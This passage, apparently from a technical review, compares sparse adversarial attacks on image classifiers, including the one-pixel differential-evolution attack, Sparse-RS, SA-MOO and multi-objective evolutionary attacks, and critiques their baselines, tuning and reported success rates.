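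White-box APGD also broke every image on that CIFAR-10 classifier, so these results don't show that GreedyPixel escapes optima that trap gradient attacks. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet images, APGD broke 99.9% and GreedyPixel broke 60.0% within 20,000 queries. When GreedyPixel also had white-box access and no query limit, it broke 100%. At eight queries per pixel, 20,000 queries cover only about 5% of a 224-by-224 image, so GreedyPixel probably failed on the rest of the images because it ran out of queries.

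Wang and colleagues argue that attacks on larger blocks can't guarantee the best result because they can't produce some patterns of single pixels. This is true if the blocks are never split, but large blocks can work better when queries are limited. The block-wise local search by Moon's group succeeded on 81.3% of ImageNet images with half as many queries and a tighter limit of 0.01, although on a different classifier. GreedyPixel's comparisons omit that attack, Square Attack as a separate black-box attack, and every population-based search. GreedyPixel's clearest advantage is that it changes fewer pixels, which makes the perturbation harder to see.

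## Comparisons on images when only a few pixels may change

A sparse attack may change only a few pixels, but it can usually give each of them any colour. The attacker therefore has to choose positions as well as colours. Gradients help much less with positions, because an attacker limited to one pixel has to undo that change before changing another, and so can't move gradually between them.

### Counting the choices

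A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 pixels. If the attacker may change $k$ of them, there are $\binom{1024}{k}$ possible sets of positions. The last column of the table also counts the choice of colours, assuming the attacker sets each of red, green and blue to its lowest or highest value, which gives eight colours per pixel.

| Pixels changed | Sets of positions | Candidates with eight colours per pixel |
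|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| 2 | 523,776 | 33.5 million |
| 5 | 9.3 trillion | 304 quadrillion |

*SegPAR* (2026), an attack on models that label every pixel of an image, describes finding the influential pixels as NP-hard. That applies to the general problem, but an attacker who may change only one pixel, to one of eight colours, can try every combination of pixel and colour.

### The one-pixel attack

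Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, used differential evolution to choose a single pixel and its colour. Each candidate is a list of five numbers: two coordinates and the red, green and blue values. The attack starts with 400 random candidates and makes 400 children per round, for up to 100 rounds. It follows the update rule described earlier, with $F = 0.5$, but skips the step that mixes coordinates. (The published formula adds two candidates where the rule takes their difference. That must be a misprint, because the average child would then fall outside the image.)

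Su and colleagues ran most of their tests on a Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 that includes blurred, rotated and otherwise altered images. They ran the attack on each image once for each of the nine wrong classes and counted the attack as successful if any run worked. They also attacked the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, using only images that the networks classified correctly.

| Network | Differential evolution, Kaggle images | Random search, Kaggle images | Differential evolution, ordinary images |
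|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG-16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

Allowing changes to three pixels raised the success rate on the first network to 86.5%, and allowing changes to five raised it to 86.3% on the second. Changing one pixel fooled AlexNet, an older network, on 16% of 150 ImageNet images.

The paper claims that differential evolution is less prone to local optima than greedy search or gradient descent, but under the one-pixel limit it compares differential evolution only with random search. It also describes the random search in two incompatible ways, as 100 random changes per image and as 80,000 evaluations, the same number that differential evolution used.

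A baseline of 100 guesses fits the results better than one of 80,000. Suppose an image has only one pixel that can be changed to cause an error, and only a twentieth of all colours work there. Then 80,000 random guesses would find an error 98% of the time, while 100 guesses would find one about 0.5% of the time. If the baseline really used 80,000 guesses, errors on VGG-16 must typically be even rarer than this on nearly half the images, and differential evolution must still have found them.

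If the baseline used 100 guesses, the comparison shows little about whether evolution helped, because each run of differential evolution starts with 400 random candidates. For an image on which one random change in 200 causes an error, 100 guesses succeed 39% of the time and 400 succeed 87%. Evolution probably did help, since the attacks took an average of 31 to 50 rounds on these three networks. But a run stopped only when the target class passed 50%, so the first error may have come earlier.

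Trying every pixel in all eight extreme colours, as CornerSearch, an earlier attack by Croce and Hein, does in its first step, would be a better baseline. It takes 8,192 queries, fewer than the 12,400 to 20,000 that differential evolution averaged on these networks. This baseline could miss an error that needs an intermediate colour, but it would show how many images require a more sophisticated search.

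Differential evolution may also be poorly suited to this task. It generates new candidate positions by adding the difference between two positions to a third, which is useful only if nearby pixels have similar effects. Roith and colleagues note that the loss in a one-pixel attack has only weak structure, and the weaker the structure, the closer these moves are to random guesses.

### Other evolutionary algorithms on one pixel

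*A Comparative Analysis of Evolutionary Adversarial One-Pixel Attacks* (Clare, Marques and Correia, 2024) compares differential evolution, genetic algorithms and CMA-ES on CIFAR-10. It measures success rates, evaluations, distortion, how many different errors each algorithm found per image, and how much of the search space it covered. Keeping a population of candidates may be more useful for finding many different errors and covering the search space than for finding one error. The comparison can show which of the three algorithms is best at finding one error, but not whether a search with a single candidate would do as well.

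*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists success rates of 42–71% for differential evolution, about 40% for a genetic algorithm and 26–50% for CMA-ES. The algorithms can't be ranked by these figures because the range for differential evolution comes from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while the range for CMA-ES comes from traffic signs and handwritten digits.

### Sparse-RS

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, used random search with a single candidate:

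1. Pick $k$ pixels at random and give each one of the eight extreme colours.
2. Restore some of the changed pixels, and change the same number of other pixels to random extreme colours.
3. Query the model and keep the new image if the margin between the correct class and the best wrong class improves.
4. Return to step 2, exchanging fewer pixels as the attack goes on.

The exchange in step 2 is the move that greedy search lacked in the three-word example.

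Croce and colleagues also proved how quickly such exchanges work on a linear model. Suppose there are $d$ pixels, each with one possible change, and the attack exchanges one pixel at a time. The attacker wants $k$ changes that all rank among the best $m$. If $i$ of the current changes already qualify, an exchange adds another when it removes one of the $k-i$ that don't and picks one of the $m-i$ remaining good ones. Starting with none, the expected number of queries is

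$$(d-k)\,k \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{1}{(k-i)(m-i)}.$$

The attack needs about 247 queries on average to find five changes among the best 50 in an image of 1,024 pixels, whereas picking a fresh random set of five each time would take about 4.4 million. Most of the 9.3 trillion possible sets of positions don't matter to a search that keeps its partial progress, even if it keeps only one candidate. Real networks are not linear, so two pixel changes may work only together, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

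The ImageNet experiment compared the attack with several others, allowing each to change at most 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image. The table gives error rates under attack, which include images the network misclassified before any attack. PGD₀ is a version of PGD that keeps only the largest pixel changes.

| Attack | Access | Query limit | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | White-box | None stated | 87.0% | 81.2% |
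| PGD₀ with estimated gradients | Score-based | 10,000 | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| CornerSearch (100 images) | Score-based | 600,000 | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| Sparse-RS | Score-based | 10,000 | 98.2% | 95.8% |

When allowed to change 150 pixels, Sparse-RS succeeded on every image against VGG-16, using an average of 171 queries. The median was only 25, so half the images needed very little search.

Sparse-RS also beat PGD₀ on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 24 pixels allowed, by 85.7% to 68.7% on one and 81.0% to 72.7% on the other. Croce and colleagues attribute this to the discrete limit, which they say makes continuous methods more likely to get stuck at poor optima. The results fit that explanation, but a black-box attack can also win because the white-box attack was badly designed. In either case, Sparse-RS did better by changing the moves while still keeping only one candidate.

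### A population of two

In *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, Williams and Li (2023) object that Sparse-RS leaves conspicuous dots of extreme colour. Their attack, SA-MOO, is designed to cause an error while keeping the overall change small. It creates new candidates by exchanging pixels between two parents, then mutates them with a move adapted from Sparse-RS.

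The original Sparse-RS gives each changed pixel one of eight colours, while SA-MOO can also leave any of the three colour channels unchanged, which gives it 27 options. Williams and Li therefore built a version of Sparse-RS with the same options and the same rule for comparing candidates as SA-MOO. Both attacks could change up to 24 pixels with 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, and up to 150 pixels with 5,000 queries on ImageNet. The table shows four tests on adversarially trained classifiers and one on an ordinary ResNet-50.

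| Test | SA-MOO success | Adapted Sparse-RS success | SA-MOO pixels | Adapted Sparse-RS pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | 84.4% | 83.5% | 15.0 | 21.1 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen class | 44.2% | 44.2% | 18.4 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, first robust classifier | 99.2% | 97.2% | 134.0 | 146.7 |
| ImageNet, second robust classifier | 99.2% | 97.6% | 133.8 | 142.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 96.9% | 130.6 | 134.4 |

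(The caption for the CIFAR-10 results seems to swap the two kinds of attack. The assignment here follows the paper's text and its other results.)

SA-MOO's success rate was at most two percentage points higher, but it changed 29% fewer pixels in the first test and 3% fewer in the last. The population is unlikely to explain these differences, because it had only two members. Removing crossover made no difference to the results. Williams and Li explain that two candidates soon become alike, after which the search relies on mutation alone.

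The adapted Sparse-RS used the same comparison rule, so optimising two goals can't explain the difference. Under this rule, candidates that cause an error rank above those that don't. Those that cause an error are ranked by the size of the change, smallest first, and the rest by loss, lowest first. Because this produces a single ranking, the attack optimises its goals one after the other and doesn't need a population to store compromises between them.

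The remaining differences are the second stored candidate and the size of the mutations. Williams and Li tuned the mutation size on CIFAR-10, with one of the classifiers they later used to compare the attacks. They left Sparse-RS at its original settings, although they had changed its colours and its goal. Tuning might therefore account for much of the gap in the number of pixels changed. They could test this by tuning both attacks equally and then running SA-MOO with one, two and 20 stored candidates on the same query budget.

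### One goal or two

The usual way to pursue two goals is to keep each candidate unless another is better on one goal and at least as good on the other. When Williams and Li gave SA-MOO this rule, success in the chosen-class test fell from 44.2% to 8.6%, probably because the rule keeps a tiny change even when it is far from causing an error, and that change then takes one of only two places.

A larger study at TU Delft points the same way. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2024), in *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples*, compared one single-goal attack with four that also tried to change few pixels. All five used 20 candidates for up to 600 rounds, and the same three moves:

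- add one or more changed pixels;
- remove a changed pixel;
- adjust colours by differential evolution.

Bartlett and colleagues compared versions of an attack that differed mainly in how they chose which candidates to keep. They used 150 images and five ImageNet classifiers, and ran each combination of version, image and classifier ten times, for 37,500 runs in all. The single-goal version succeeded significantly more often than the others and was the fastest. A two-goal version using NSGA-II, a standard method for balancing several goals, changed the fewest pixels. Another two-goal version, using MOEA/D, matched the single-goal version's median success rate of 100% but changed significantly more pixels than any other.

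Pursuing two goals therefore made the changes smaller but lowered the success rate. The smaller changes are partly due to the stopping rule. After the classifier's first error, every version ran for up to 20 more rounds. The single-goal version used them to raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer, while the two-goal versions could use them to reduce the number of changed pixels.

An attacker can also shrink the change after the attack succeeds. The Delft group's clean-up step picks a changed pixel, moves its colour back towards the original in small steps, and leaves it at the original colour if the image stays misclassified throughout. This step reduced the number of changed pixels further, and it works on one image at a time. To show that NSGA-II is worth its lower success rate, the researchers would have to compare it with the single-goal attack followed by this clean-up,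 allowing both the same number of queries.

A search with two goals can also combine them in one score. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) does this in a five-pixel attack by including the size of the change in each candidate's score. The average change was 19 per colour channel on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with 123 to 145 for the one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10. The extra pixels may explain part of that reduction.

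### Sparse attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly moved from evolutionary search to other ways of choosing pixels. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes how score-based and decision-based attacks moved from evolutionary search to reinforcement learning and then to Bayesian search. *RLGPA* (2026) applies reinforcement learning when the attacker sees only the final label. It starts from an image the model already misclassifies and learns how to restore pixels while keeping the image misclassified. *STROKE* (2026) covers parts of the image with simple shapes, so its results aren't comparable with those of attacks that choose pixels freely.

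Single-candidate search still looks strongest for measuring robustness to sparse attacks, although these papers differ too much in the access and limits they give attacks to support a full ranking. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes an ensemble of two gradient attacks and Sparse-RS, none of which evolves a population. The ensemble counts an image as broken if any of the three attacks succeeds.

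However, Sparse-RS left 35% to 61% of images unbroken on classifiers trained against sparse perturbations. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* attributes Sparse-RS's slowness to choosing pixels blindly and filling them with random values, even where the gradient is informative. The paper's white-box attack keeps the random search but uses the gradient to propose which pixels to change and which extreme colours to give them. It accepts a proposal only if the measured loss improves, so a misleading gradient wastes a query but can't make the current candidate worse.
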